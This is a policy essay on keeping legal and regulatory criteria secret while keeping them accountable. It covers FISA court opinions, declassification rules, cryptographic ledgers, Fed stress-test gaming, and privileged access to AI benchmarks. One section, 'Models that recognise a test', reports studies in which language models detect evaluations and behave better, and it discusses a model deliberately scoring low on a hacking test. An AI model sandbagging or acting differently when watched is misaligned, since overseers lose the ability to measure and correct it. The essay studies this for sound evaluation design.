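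Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had interpreted the law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. They found out in June 2013, when the Guardian published an order to Verizon that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

The government then declassified many of the court's records. They showed that no judge of the court had written an opinion explaining this reading of "relevant" until August 2013, seven years after the first order. A commitment made in 2006 could have fixed the text of the order, but there was no written reasoning to commit to. The records also showed that the NSA had broken the court's conditions. In 2009 a judge found that it had been checking new records against a list of phone numbers, most of which had not met the required standard of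 suspicion. In 2015 a federal appeals court, having heard both sides, ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme.

### What section 402 requires

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the bulk collection, and section 402 dealt with the secrecy of the court's opinions. As codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, it applies to every opinion by the court, or by the court that reviews its decisions, that includes "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". The Director of National Intelligence must consult the attorney general, review each such opinion for declassification and publish as much of it as practicable, though a redacted version satisfies the requirement.

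The director can withhold the whole opinion if that is necessary to protect national security or intelligence sources and methods. In that case the attorney general writes an unclassified summary of the court's interpretation for the public. The summary must state that it is not part of the opinion. Americans would have learned more about section 215 from a one-sentence summary in 2006 than they did in the next seven years. But the attorney general's department argues the government's case before the court, so the side that asked for the ruling also writes the summary.

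The section doesn't specify who decides whether an interpretation is significant, and for almost nine years it set no deadline for reviews. In April 2024 Congress gave the director 180 days to finish each review, counted from when the review starts, but the section sets no deadline for starting one.

Older opinions came out slowly. According to a filing from Yale Law School, the parties to a motion for their release finished their written arguments in December 2013, and the court had still not acted when Congress passed the new law in 2015. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued in April 2016, arguing that section 402 covered significant opinions of any age. More than a year after the act passed, the government had not used it to release any opinion from before June 2015. In October 2018, EFF was still litigating over six significant opinions that the government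 was withholding in full (EFF, 2018). An EFF post reprinted in Techdirt's *section 702* archive links to the group's August 2022 announcement that the government had released rulings EFF had sought.

### The opinion of March 2026

The system worked fairly well for new opinions in 2025. On 12 September, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) released a redacted opinion from March on Section 702, the part of FISA that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications, including their messages with Americans. In August, it had released two related redacted opinions, from February and April.

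The court issued another opinion on Section 702 on 17 March 2026. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, says the court objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the legally required approvals, written justifications or records. The court nevertheless approved another year of surveillance. The American Prospect (2026), citing talking points the administration sent to Congress, reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the filters.

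Congress received the classified opinion in April. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes a letter in which the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days. The administration did not do so. On 3 June, with a vote on Section 702 approaching, Wyden (2026) urged his colleagues to read his classified letter describing the court's findings. Senators could therefore learn about the findings but could not discuss them with voters.

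The administration has said publicly that reviews finish within 180 days of an opinion's date, which in this case meant 13 September. On 30 April, Wyden read into the record a letter in which Cotton and Warner wrote that the review was already under way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*. If Cotton and Warner were right, the statutory deadline passed by 27 October at the latest, even if the statute counts from the start of the review, as officials might argue.

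In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) argues that the government is breaking the law. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November. The privacy group EPIC has sued for the opinion. Section 702 has lapsed, and EPIC describes the court's order as the only legal document keeping the surveillance programme running.

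Section 402 makes no one outside the executive branch responsible for publishing an opinion when the deadline passes. The court and the intelligence committees have copies, but the public depends on the director to release the opinion.

### The general timetable for classified records

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the timetable for declassifying most other classified information. Officials who classify something must choose a specific date or event at which it will stop being secret, based on how long it will remain sensitive. They must mark this on the document, along with their identity and a brief reason for classifying it. The White House's *21st Century Government* says the order was the first to establish that no record may stay classified indefinitely.

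| Time | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| The chosen date or event | The information becomes public automatically |
| 10 years | The default if the official can't determine an earlier date or event, though the official may choose up to 25 years |
| 25 years | Records of permanent historical value become declassified on 31 December, reviewed or not, unless an exemption applies |
| 50 years | Most exempted records become declassified, but not those that reveal human sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction |
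| 75 years | The remaining records become declassified unless an appeals panel approves a further exemption |

The nine exemptions from declassification at 25 years cover intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, code-making and code-breaking, advanced weapons technology, war plans, foreign relations, the protection of the president, emergency plans and current vulnerabilities, and material that a statute or treaty keeps secret. An agency must normally notify the panel a year in advance, explain why it needs the exemption, and propose a new date or an "independently verifiable event". Independent verifiability is a good standard for any release trigger, because outsiders can tell when the event has happened.

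Members of the public can request a mandatory declassification review of a particular document before these dates if they describe it well enough for the agency to find it. The agency can decline if it reviewed the document in the past two years or if the information is the subject of a lawsuit. It can also refuse to confirm that the document exists if its existence is classified. If the agency refuses the request and rejects an internal appeal, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national-security departments and the National Archives.

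The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. People with authorised access can challenge a classification they think is improper. These rules would apply to an AI threshold that officials had classified to protect a favoured company, but an outsider would struggle to know there was anything to challenge.

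### A backlog of 1,200 appeals

The panel has a large backlog. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, reports in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that the panel decided 14 appeals that year, received 34 new ones and had about 1,200 pending. The panel closed another 44 because they were ineligible or the requester had withdrawn them. At those rates, the panel would need about 50 years to clear the backlog.

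In one of the 14 decisions, the panel fully declassified papers on US involvement in Laos in 1961 that the government had withheld in full. The appeal has a 2014 case number. Across all 14 appeals, the panel released 20 of 33 documents in full and six in part. These figures show that an agency's refusal is often wrong in the cases that reach the panel. They don't show that agencies are wrong about most secrets, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case.

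The office also examined nine of the guides that tell officials what to classify. Eight had defects, and one did not properly specify dates or events for declassification. There is no reliable count of the secrets the system produces. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the last government-wide figures were for 2017. Officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify that year and 49 million derivative ones, in which they carried existing secrets over into new documents. The institute blames much of the delay in declassification on referrals. The National Archives can't declassify another agency's records, so it has to send them back to that agency, which may send parts to several others.

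Technology may help a little. By June 2024, the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables because there were too many for people to read.

The 2009 order still appears to be in force. The Information Security Oversight Office reports that the White House began trying to overhaul it in 2022, but that the talks had produced no new policy by the end of fiscal year 2024.

Presidents can also release secrets early. In July 2026 President Trump said that his acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A former official warned that careless releases could ruin the government's hacking tools or get people killed. Such discretion also permits selective opening, because an official can release the old thresholds that make the agency look careful and leave the others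 for the 25-year deadline.

### Ten years and an AI threshold

If the agencies classified the threshold for covered frontier models on 1 August 2026, the public could read it in August 2036 under the ten-year default, or in August 2051 under the 25-year maximum. A threshold classified in August 2016 under the ten-year default would have become public in August 2026, and it would predate GPT-2.

AI developers replace their models much faster than that. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had a successor, Mythos 5, in use by early June. A threshold might last several months or a year before the agencies had to change the tasks or the cut-off. If they changed it every year, they would have about ten retired versions in the safe before the oldest became public. Ten years is also longer than two presidential terms, so most of the officials who could answer for the decision would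 have left.

Some of the material may need to stay secret for decades. A task that copies a flaw in old industrial equipment could stay dangerous that long, and the exemptions for code-breaking and current vulnerabilities might extend its secrecy to 50 years.

The agencies could schedule the threshold for declassification when they replace it, since the order accepts an event as well as a date. If they followed the order, they must already have assigned a date or event to the current threshold, but they haven't told the public what it is. They could disclose that date or event without revealing anything about the tasks.

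Section 402 suggests a more suitable interval. The agencies could publish either the redacted rule or a short summary within 180 days of each change, for example that they had raised the cut-off and doubled the number of tasks. If they had made a cryptographic commitment to the full text when they adopted it, a congressional committee could check the summary against that text.

### A public ledger for sealed orders

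Information can also stay secret longer than necessary because people forget about it. US judges often seal orders that let police obtain a suspect's emails or other data from a technology company, so that the suspect doesn't find out. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, found that courts forgot many of their sealed orders, so seals meant to be temporary became permanent. Suspects could not appeal against orders they did not know about, and the companies had little reason to appeal. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with details such as the type of crime and the length of the seal.

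In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues developed this into a cryptographic system built around a permanent public ledger.

1. A judge approves a request and posts a commitment to the order, with at least the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police agency posts a commitment to the request it is sending the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. It sends the company the request, the order and the nonce.
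3. The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request matches the agency's commitment. It supplies the data and posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that it handed over only what the order covered.
4. Anyone can check the proofs. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment, and the ledger shows that the date has passed.

The second step is meant to stop officials who forge court orders. Frankle and colleagues cite a 2016 report that a Brooklyn prosecutor forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. A forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have made a valid proof.

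A proof that identifies the matching order could reveal sensitive details, such as which judge approved it and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of 1,000 recent orders, for example, without revealing which. If even the existence of an order is sensitive, the judge can sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts.

Frankle and colleagues built simple proofs that show either that someone knows the text behind a commitment or that two commitments contain the same text, such as an email address. They can show that the police asked for the account the judge approved, but not that the judge was right to approve it.

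### Adding up secret numbers

Smith also wanted the public to know how much surveillance was taking place. No court has the full figures, and judges may not want to show one another their sealed cases. Secure multiparty computation lets several people calculate a result from their private numbers without revealing those numbers.

Suppose three judges have issued 4, 7 and 2 orders respectively. They use arithmetic that wraps round at 100, so 104 counts as 4. Each judge splits their number into three parts, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the number. The judge then sends each part to a different server.

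| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 61 | 88 | 55 | 204 → 4 |
| Judge 2 | 20 | 35 | 52 | 107 → 7 |
| Judge 3 | 90 | 3 | 9 | 102 → 2 |
| Server's total | 171 → 71 | 126 → 26 | 116 → 16 | 113 → 13 |

The servers publish only their totals, which add up to 13, the correct number of orders. Server A receives 61 from Judge 1, but that number gives no information about the 4. Even two servers working together could not find the 4, because the missing part could be any number from 0 to 99.

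In the proposed system, the twelve regional federal appeals courts would run the servers. The judges' figures would stay private as long as at least one of the twelve servers remained secure. Lower-court judges would each send twelve messages and could then go offline. With more computation, the servers could also compute statistics such as the number of judges who had issued more than ten orders to Google.

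Frankle and colleagues tested the parts of the system on a 16-core computer.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Adding up figures from 300 judges, all taking part directly | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through twelve courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a proof that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a proof that a request matches one of 1,000 orders | 338 milliseconds |

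Counting how many judges exceeded a limit took much longer, tens of minutes in the larger tests. The tests used random figures and ran all the parties on one machine, and the time for the twelve courts excludes the messages from the judges. A real system would be slower, but courts would need these totals only once or twice a year. Each proof is 287 bytes, though the keys for making all the types of proof take up about a gigabyte.

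### What the ledger leaves to trust

The ledger can't show that an entry matches what happened. Frankle and colleagues say accurate entries "cannot be enforced using technological means alone" and rely partly on the participants watching one another. A company can tell the judge if the request it receives differs from the one the agency committed to, and the agency can report a company that supplies too much data. But if the two conspire and post nothing, the ledger will look normal. The remaining safeguard is the trial, where a judge can ask for the ledger entries behind the evidence.

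The design also assumes that judges post every order, and it can't force them to open one when the seal expires. Setting up the proof system requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept a copy could use them to prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the numbers jointly. The proofs are then safe if at least one institution is honest and destroys its share.

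No court appears to have adopted the system. *MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests* (2018) quotes Smith as hoping that court administrators would embrace it "once this proof of concept becomes reality".

Frankle and colleagues suggest that the surveillance court could use their system too, noting that the court has complained that it can't independently check whether agencies obey its orders. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park had already proposed a related scheme for that court that could run on a public blockchain. But surveillance would often lack the safeguard of a trial, because intelligence agencies may keep what they collect secret permanently.

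The phone-records programme would also have passed the main test. The court ordered companies to hand over all their call records and the NSA asked for all of them, so a proof that the request matched the order would have been valid. A published count of orders would have looked small, because one order covered every customer of a phone company. A count of the people affected would have exposed the programme, so the government would probably have refused to publish that count.

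Joint computation has a different weakness when applied to frontier AI, where a total can reveal individual results because only a few companies build the most advanced models. If several research centres tested models for the government, they could publish how many had exceeded the threshold without sharing their individual results. A total across hundreds of judges hides each judge's figure, but if the centres announced that all four models they tested had exceeded the threshold, everyone would know the result for each model.

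## Gaming and secrecy: bank stress tests and private AI benchmarks

Organizations that keep a criterion secret often argue that people would game a public one. For years the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave this reason for withholding part of the models in its annual stress test, saying that banks could otherwise arrange their business to suit the models. It published the models in October 2025, over the objections of Michael Barr, a governor who used to oversee bank supervision. A further problem with AI benchmarks is that some developers have had better access than others to tests that were supposed to be hidden.

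### How the stress test works

The Fed and the Treasury ran the first test in 2009, when investors did not know which banks faced the worst mortgage losses. They estimated how 19 large banks would fare in a deeper recession and required ten of them to raise $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten found private money within six months, as Barr (2025) recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*.

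The Fed now designs a hypothetical severe recession every year and uses 21 component models to estimate each large bank's losses and income over nine quarters. It measures the bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) as a percentage of its assets, weighted by risk. Since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital the bank must hold.

Suppose a bank starts at 12% and the models predict a low point of 9%. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points, to the 3-point fall, so the bank needs a buffer of 3.5% on top of the ordinary minimum. If the bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, cutting the buffer by a tenth of a point would free $1 billion for its shareholders.

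Banks learned the scenario by 15 February each year and their results in June, but they never had the complete models. From 2019 the Fed published some equations, lists of the most important variables, and estimated losses on made-up portfolios of loans. From these, a bank could see roughly how the Fed treated a type of loan.

The timing of the test also made gaming harder. The Fed used each bank's balance sheet as of 31 December, a date before it released the scenario. A bank that learned in February that the scenario included a crash in office prices was too late to remove office loans from the balance sheet being tested.

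### The case for hiding the models

In a 2019 Federal Register notice, the Fed argued that banks with its full models could change their businesses to get better results without reducing their risks. They might also crowd into assets the models treated leniently, so that one shock would hurt them all. And they might copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which every bank overlooked the same risks. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they all prepared for one government hacking test and stopped looking for dangers it didn't cover.

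Some banks asked for more detail in private. The Fed refused, because it only shared information about the test with banks if it also made it public. The White House took the opposite approach when it briefed a few companies on its AI framework.

Barr's best example of gaming is the "macro hedge". In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Investors thought such a recession very unlikely, so the contracts were cheap. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But as a real recession developed, a bank would have had to keep renewing the contracts at prohibitive prices.

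This is good evidence that banks game stress tests, but weaker evidence for keeping the models secret. The banks needed to know only that the test would involve a deep recession, and that was public. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by examining the banks rather than by hiding more of the test.

Banks could also learn about the hidden models from past results. In a 2015 paper, *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that the losses projected for individual banks in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those for 2014. A bank could therefore predict much of its next result without seeing the models. Repeated verdicts can reveal a secret AI threshold in a similar way.

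Supporters of secrecy also cite an earlier test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the government rescued in 2008. One commenter told the Fed that full disclosure had made that test ineffective. Barr says the test became formulaic and missed growing risks. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in a 2015 study that the regulator had left the model's estimates unchanged for years. Their finding is stronger evidence that a published model can become outdated than that the companies gamed it.

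Critics of secrecy reply that hidden models may be bad. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the models' accuracy and that inaccurate models can misdirect banks' resources. The House Financial Services Committee has published the argument that if disclosure improved a bank's results without reducing its risk, the fault would lie in the model. That is partly right, but every model has faults, and publication reveals them to people who want to exploit them as well as to people who want to fix them. Whether publication helps therefore depends largely on how quickly the regulator can fix the faults.

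In a paper for the Boston Fed, Guynn makes a different case for openness, based on legitimacy. Guynn would allow secrecy only to prevent a specific, serious and immediate harm, such as a financial panic, or to encourage firms to share proprietary information. Under that standard, an AI agency could probably withhold a working attack but not its whole procedure.

### The lawsuit and the published models

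On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. Bank trade associations still sued it that month. They objected that opaque models helped set binding capital requirements, and argued that the Fed should publish the models and scenarios as proposals for public comment. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

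In October 2025, the Federal Reserve published its proposal *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* and released the models' equations, variables and coefficients, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to publish these details every year, invite comments on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models, and answer substantive comments before making those changes. It expected disclosure to help outside experts improve the models and banks plan better.

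Publication lets a bank largely check whether the Fed applied the test as written, because the bank can run the published equations on its own data and compare the answer with the official result. Other people can't fully repeat the calculation because they don't have the bank's confidential data.

The Fed also proposed testing banks on their balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December, because it now has to publish each scenario early enough for people to comment. Banks would still see the scenario too late to change the balance sheet being tested. An AI agency could similarly have a developer commit to a model's weights before the agency reveals the tasks. The developer could then train its next model on those tasks, but not the one under test.

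A known date lets a bank make its balance sheet look safer just before 30 September and reverse the changes in October. For trading losses, the Fed proposed picking a date from anywhere within a one-year window. It also decided to test banks with large trading operations against two different market shocks each year and count the worse result. A hedge against one shock would be less useful if the other did more damage.

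Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he warned that each round of comments would make the test easier, because banks would complain about models that overstated their losses and keep quiet about models that understated them. The new credit, market and operational-risk models would already have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset much of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He also criticized the Fed for acknowledging that gaming would increase without trying to estimate by how much.

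Barr's alternative was to stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Fed could then keep the models flexible and partly secret, and set the buffers by public regulation. This distinction seems useful for AI too, because a secret test that officials use only to choose which AI models to examine more closely is easier to defend than one that determines whether a company may sell its product.

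The Federal Reserve (2026) voted in February to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate them using models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called the existing buffers outdated and said this was the stagnation he had predicted. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in the June results the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. The smaller fall isn't evidence of gaming, because Barr had already described the proposed 2026 scenario as mild by past standards and the banks knew the results would not change their buffers.

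The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

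Nobody yet knows how much the banks will game the published models. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, considers fears of gaming misplaced or exaggerated. One supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said that examiners could guard against gaming by watching for changes in banks' portfolios. The macro hedges partly support the supervisor's view, since examiners did deal with them, but only after some banks had benefited.

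### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse whether a regulator should reveal the model it uses to test a bank. A bank that knows the model can game the test by choosing investments that pass even when they are bad for society, but a bank that doesn't know it may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. A bank can buy any of 20 packages of loans, ten sound and ten unsound, and it can tell which are which. The regulator's model would pass nine of the sound packages and five of the unsound ones. The bank earns $10 million from each package that passes. Society gains $10 million from a sound package that passes and loses $10 million from an unsound one. If a package fails, the bank has to sell it at a loss, and society neither gains nor loses.

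If the regulator publishes the model, the bank buys all 14 packages that pass. Society gains $90 million from the sound ones and loses $50 million from the others, a net gain of $40 million.

Now suppose the model is secret and each failure costs the bank $30 million. A sound package has a 90% chance of passing, so the bank expects to earn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = $6 million from it. An unsound package has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −$10 million. The bank buys only the sound packages, and society gains $90 million.

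If a failure costs $100 million instead, even a sound package has an expected loss of $1 million, so the bank buys nothing and society gains nothing. The regulator could solve this by making the test easier, so that all ten sound packages and six unsound ones pass. The bank would then buy the sound packages without fear of a failure but still avoid the unsound ones, because of the 40% chance of losing $100 million.

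| Policy | Cost of a failure | What the bank buys | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | Any | 9 sound, 5 unsound | $40 million |
| Secret model | $30 million | 10 sound | $90 million |
| Secret model | $100 million | Nothing | $0 |
| Secret model, easier test | $100 million | 10 sound | $100 million |

An easier secret test is the better choice in this example, but not always. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little harm. The likely reasons are that risk-seeking banks will gamble on a secret test anyway, and that gaming matters less when shortfalls do little harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2017) also found that secrecy is the wrong choice when the regulator can set the pass mark but knows too little about the bank. A single pass mark may then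 be too frightening for a cautious bank and too lenient for a bold one.

The regulator can also disclose part of its model. Among policies in which disclosure only rises or only falls across the range of the model's possible findings, the best is to set a cut-off and reveal only the findings on one side of it.

The theory supports keeping AI hacking tasks secret, because a developer that gamed them could release a model that helps attackers shut down a hospital. But a developer afraid of crossing a secret threshold might abandon a tool that would have helped the hospital find its security weaknesses. If the agency sees developers holding back useful models, it could raise the threshold or say more about what worries it, without publishing the tasks.

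### Hidden tests with privileged insiders

The theory assumes that a secret is equally secret from everyone. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, visitors ask their own questions, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers can't memorise the questions because visitors haven't written them yet. But *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

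Picking the best of many scores raises the result even when no version is better than the others. If all 27 had been equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest would have come out about 20 points too high on average. This is selective opening again, except that here the party taking the test chooses which result to reveal.

The favoured companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiments, training on such data improved a model's relative performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. The site's operators disputed the charge of unfairness and said that any developer could submit several versions. Either way, visitors to the leaderboard could not see how many versions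 a developer had tried before getting a score.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI kept unpublished so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role.

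Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10%. Epoch AI suggested innocent reasons for the gap, including a different version of the model, less computing power and a different selection of problems. Still, outsiders had to rely on an unwritten promise from the company whose model was being tested. Publishing the answers as hashes, as *Hashmarks* proposes, would not have helped, because OpenAI had the solutions in plain text.

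Epoch AI did withhold the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on equally hard held-out ones, the developer may have trained on the answers. An AI agency could withhold a similar set from its contractors and any company that helps write its tasks.

In both cases, secrecy defeats its purpose of preventing gaming when a few participants have access to the test. Those few gain an advantage that readers have no reason to suspect, whereas readers know to discount scores on a public test because every developer can prepare for it. The Fed's old rule against private briefings was therefore a sensible precaution.

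### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a bank's mortgages, might behave differently because an examiner is watching. For the 2025 study *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

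Later that year, Anthropic reported that about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained remarks by the model that it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of this suspicion, it misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that models can behave better when they recognise a test. METR raised the same concern in its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6.

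Hiding the pass mark doesn't prevent this. A model that recognises a hacking test and deliberately does badly can score close to zero, which is below the cut-off whether that is 20 tasks or 40. This can happen without anyone at the company being involved. The agency would do better to make its tasks resemble real work, and to train a copy of the model to perform as well as it can, then check whether the score rises sharply.

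Keeping the tasks secret may help a little. Models learn from public text, so detailed descriptions of a test's format could help them recognise the test. This is a reason to withhold realistic details of the test environment, even those that would otherwise seem harmless.

### Which parts to keep secret

The Fed's experience and the AI cases suggest a rough division.

| Part of the criterion | Does publishing it make gaming easier? |
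|---|---|
| Current tasks and answers | Yes, because developers can train on them |
| Exact formulas and weights | Yes, because people can look for whatever they undervalue |
| The cut-off | Only a little, unless developers can control their scores |
| The kind of ability the test measures | Usually not much |
| Who decides, and how to appeal | Usually not much |
| What happens to a model that exceeds the cut-off | Usually not much |

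A holder could therefore publish a good deal without revealing the test. A developer might know that the NSA measures a model's ability to break into industrial networks, that the agency's director decides, and that a 30-day review follows. The developer could still struggle to lower the model's score without making it worse at breaking into networks, which is the result the agency wants.

The division fails when the measure doesn't track the danger well. The macro hedges worked because a bank could do well in a hypothetical recession without being ready for a real one, so the bank only needed to know what kind of scenario to expect. An AI agency would have the same problem if it announced that it tested only whether a model could write attack code in one programming language, because a developer could remove that skill and leave the others intact.

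It also fails when the rule is little more than the quantity it measures. If an agency reviews every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, only the threshold is left to hide.

Publishing the consequences can create bad incentives if they change abruptly at a known cutoff. Stress-test rules generally apply to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, which gives a bank with $99 billion a reason to stay small or to grow in ways that don't count toward the cutoff. The reported US definition of a covered frontier model includes only closed-source models, so a developer could avoid a review by releasing the weights, which might be more dangerous. Keeping that part of the definition secret would not improve it.

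Naming the decision-makers can expose them to lobbying or threats. An agency can usually reduce this risk by naming the office responsible and keeping junior testers' names private. Hiding who is in charge would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

A holder that is unsure where to draw the line should probably publish what seems safest first and more over time. The Fed did this, publishing made-up loan portfolios in 2019 and the full models six years later. It can't take the models back if banks turn out to exploit them, as Barr pointed out, so it would have to replace them.

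## A combined procedure for a secret capability threshold

An agency that keeps its tasks and cut-off secret can combine the checks above, because each covers a gap in the others. A commitment fixes the rule but not how testers apply it, and an enclave can accurately record a test under a rule that officials changed the week before. Medicine has used part of this combination in clinical trial registries for two decades, and its experience shows the risk of leaving out a step.

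### Sealing the model, the test and the log

A recent proposal for AI companies' safety tests has three steps. The company publishes a hash of every model it sells, so customers can tell when a model has changed under the same name. It runs its safety tests in an enclave, which records and signs complete transcripts. Finally, it places a copy of the model in escrow with an outside party until an agreed event, such as when freely available models outperform it on every risk the company tracks. The outside party then publishes the model, and anyone can check the hash and rerun the tests. Reruns match only if the company has fixed every source of randomness.

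The spread of stronger free models is a sensible trigger, but a company could postpone it indefinitely by adding a risk on which no free model does well. In the meantime, thieves would have a reason to attack the escrow copy. The proposal also omits the rule that turns a test result into a verdict, which is the part an agency most needs to seal.

The dates of published hashes can also reveal information. If an agency published a hash each time it tested a model, rivals could count the tests and guess whose model was under review. In the forum thread *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, one contributor suggests that AI companies could prove their logs are genuine by publishing a hash every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. Each hash commits to the whole log so far. The company could later reveal one entry and prove that it was in the log and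 that nobody had deleted or edited anything since.

At that rate a company would publish 1.7 million hashes a day. One a day could be enough for an agency that tests a few models a month, as long as it sealed its rule at least a day before a test. Otherwise nobody could prove whether the rule or the test came first. The fixed schedule suits test records, but the agency should announce changes to the rule separately, because outsiders have good reason to know when the rule changed.

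Even with regular hashes, a company could patiently plant a false record in advance, as the thread's original poster points out. The poster thinks outsiders would believe a log only if the company had announced the system beforehand and let a third party check it.

### Preregistering a secret test

Scientists use preregistration as a simpler way to fix a criterion in advance. They deposit their methods and measures in a dated registry before they collect data, so they can't later choose whichever measure gave the best result. Carro, Burnell and colleagues adapt this to AI in *PREP-Eval v1.0*. Evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before the main data collection and explain every departure from it in the final report. The accompanying paper, *PREP-Eval*, describes such plans as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered".

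The 2026 report *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly calls for auditors to preregister their protocols, metrics and success criteria. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide to benchmark tests, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft starts with defining the objectives and compares writing down criteria in advance to preregistration. It is voluntary, and NIST took comments on it until the end of March.

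Hardly anyone seems to preregister AI benchmarks yet. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered information on 635 benchmarks and found no preregistration links for any of them. This result may understate how common preregistration is, because their new format introduced the field for these links, and the databases they drew on may have had no place to record them.

A registry entry can be secret at first. For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), researchers registered hashes of their study files four times in October, under an embargo that ended when the paper appeared. Readers can now check the released plan against the first hash. An agency could do the same with a longer embargo.

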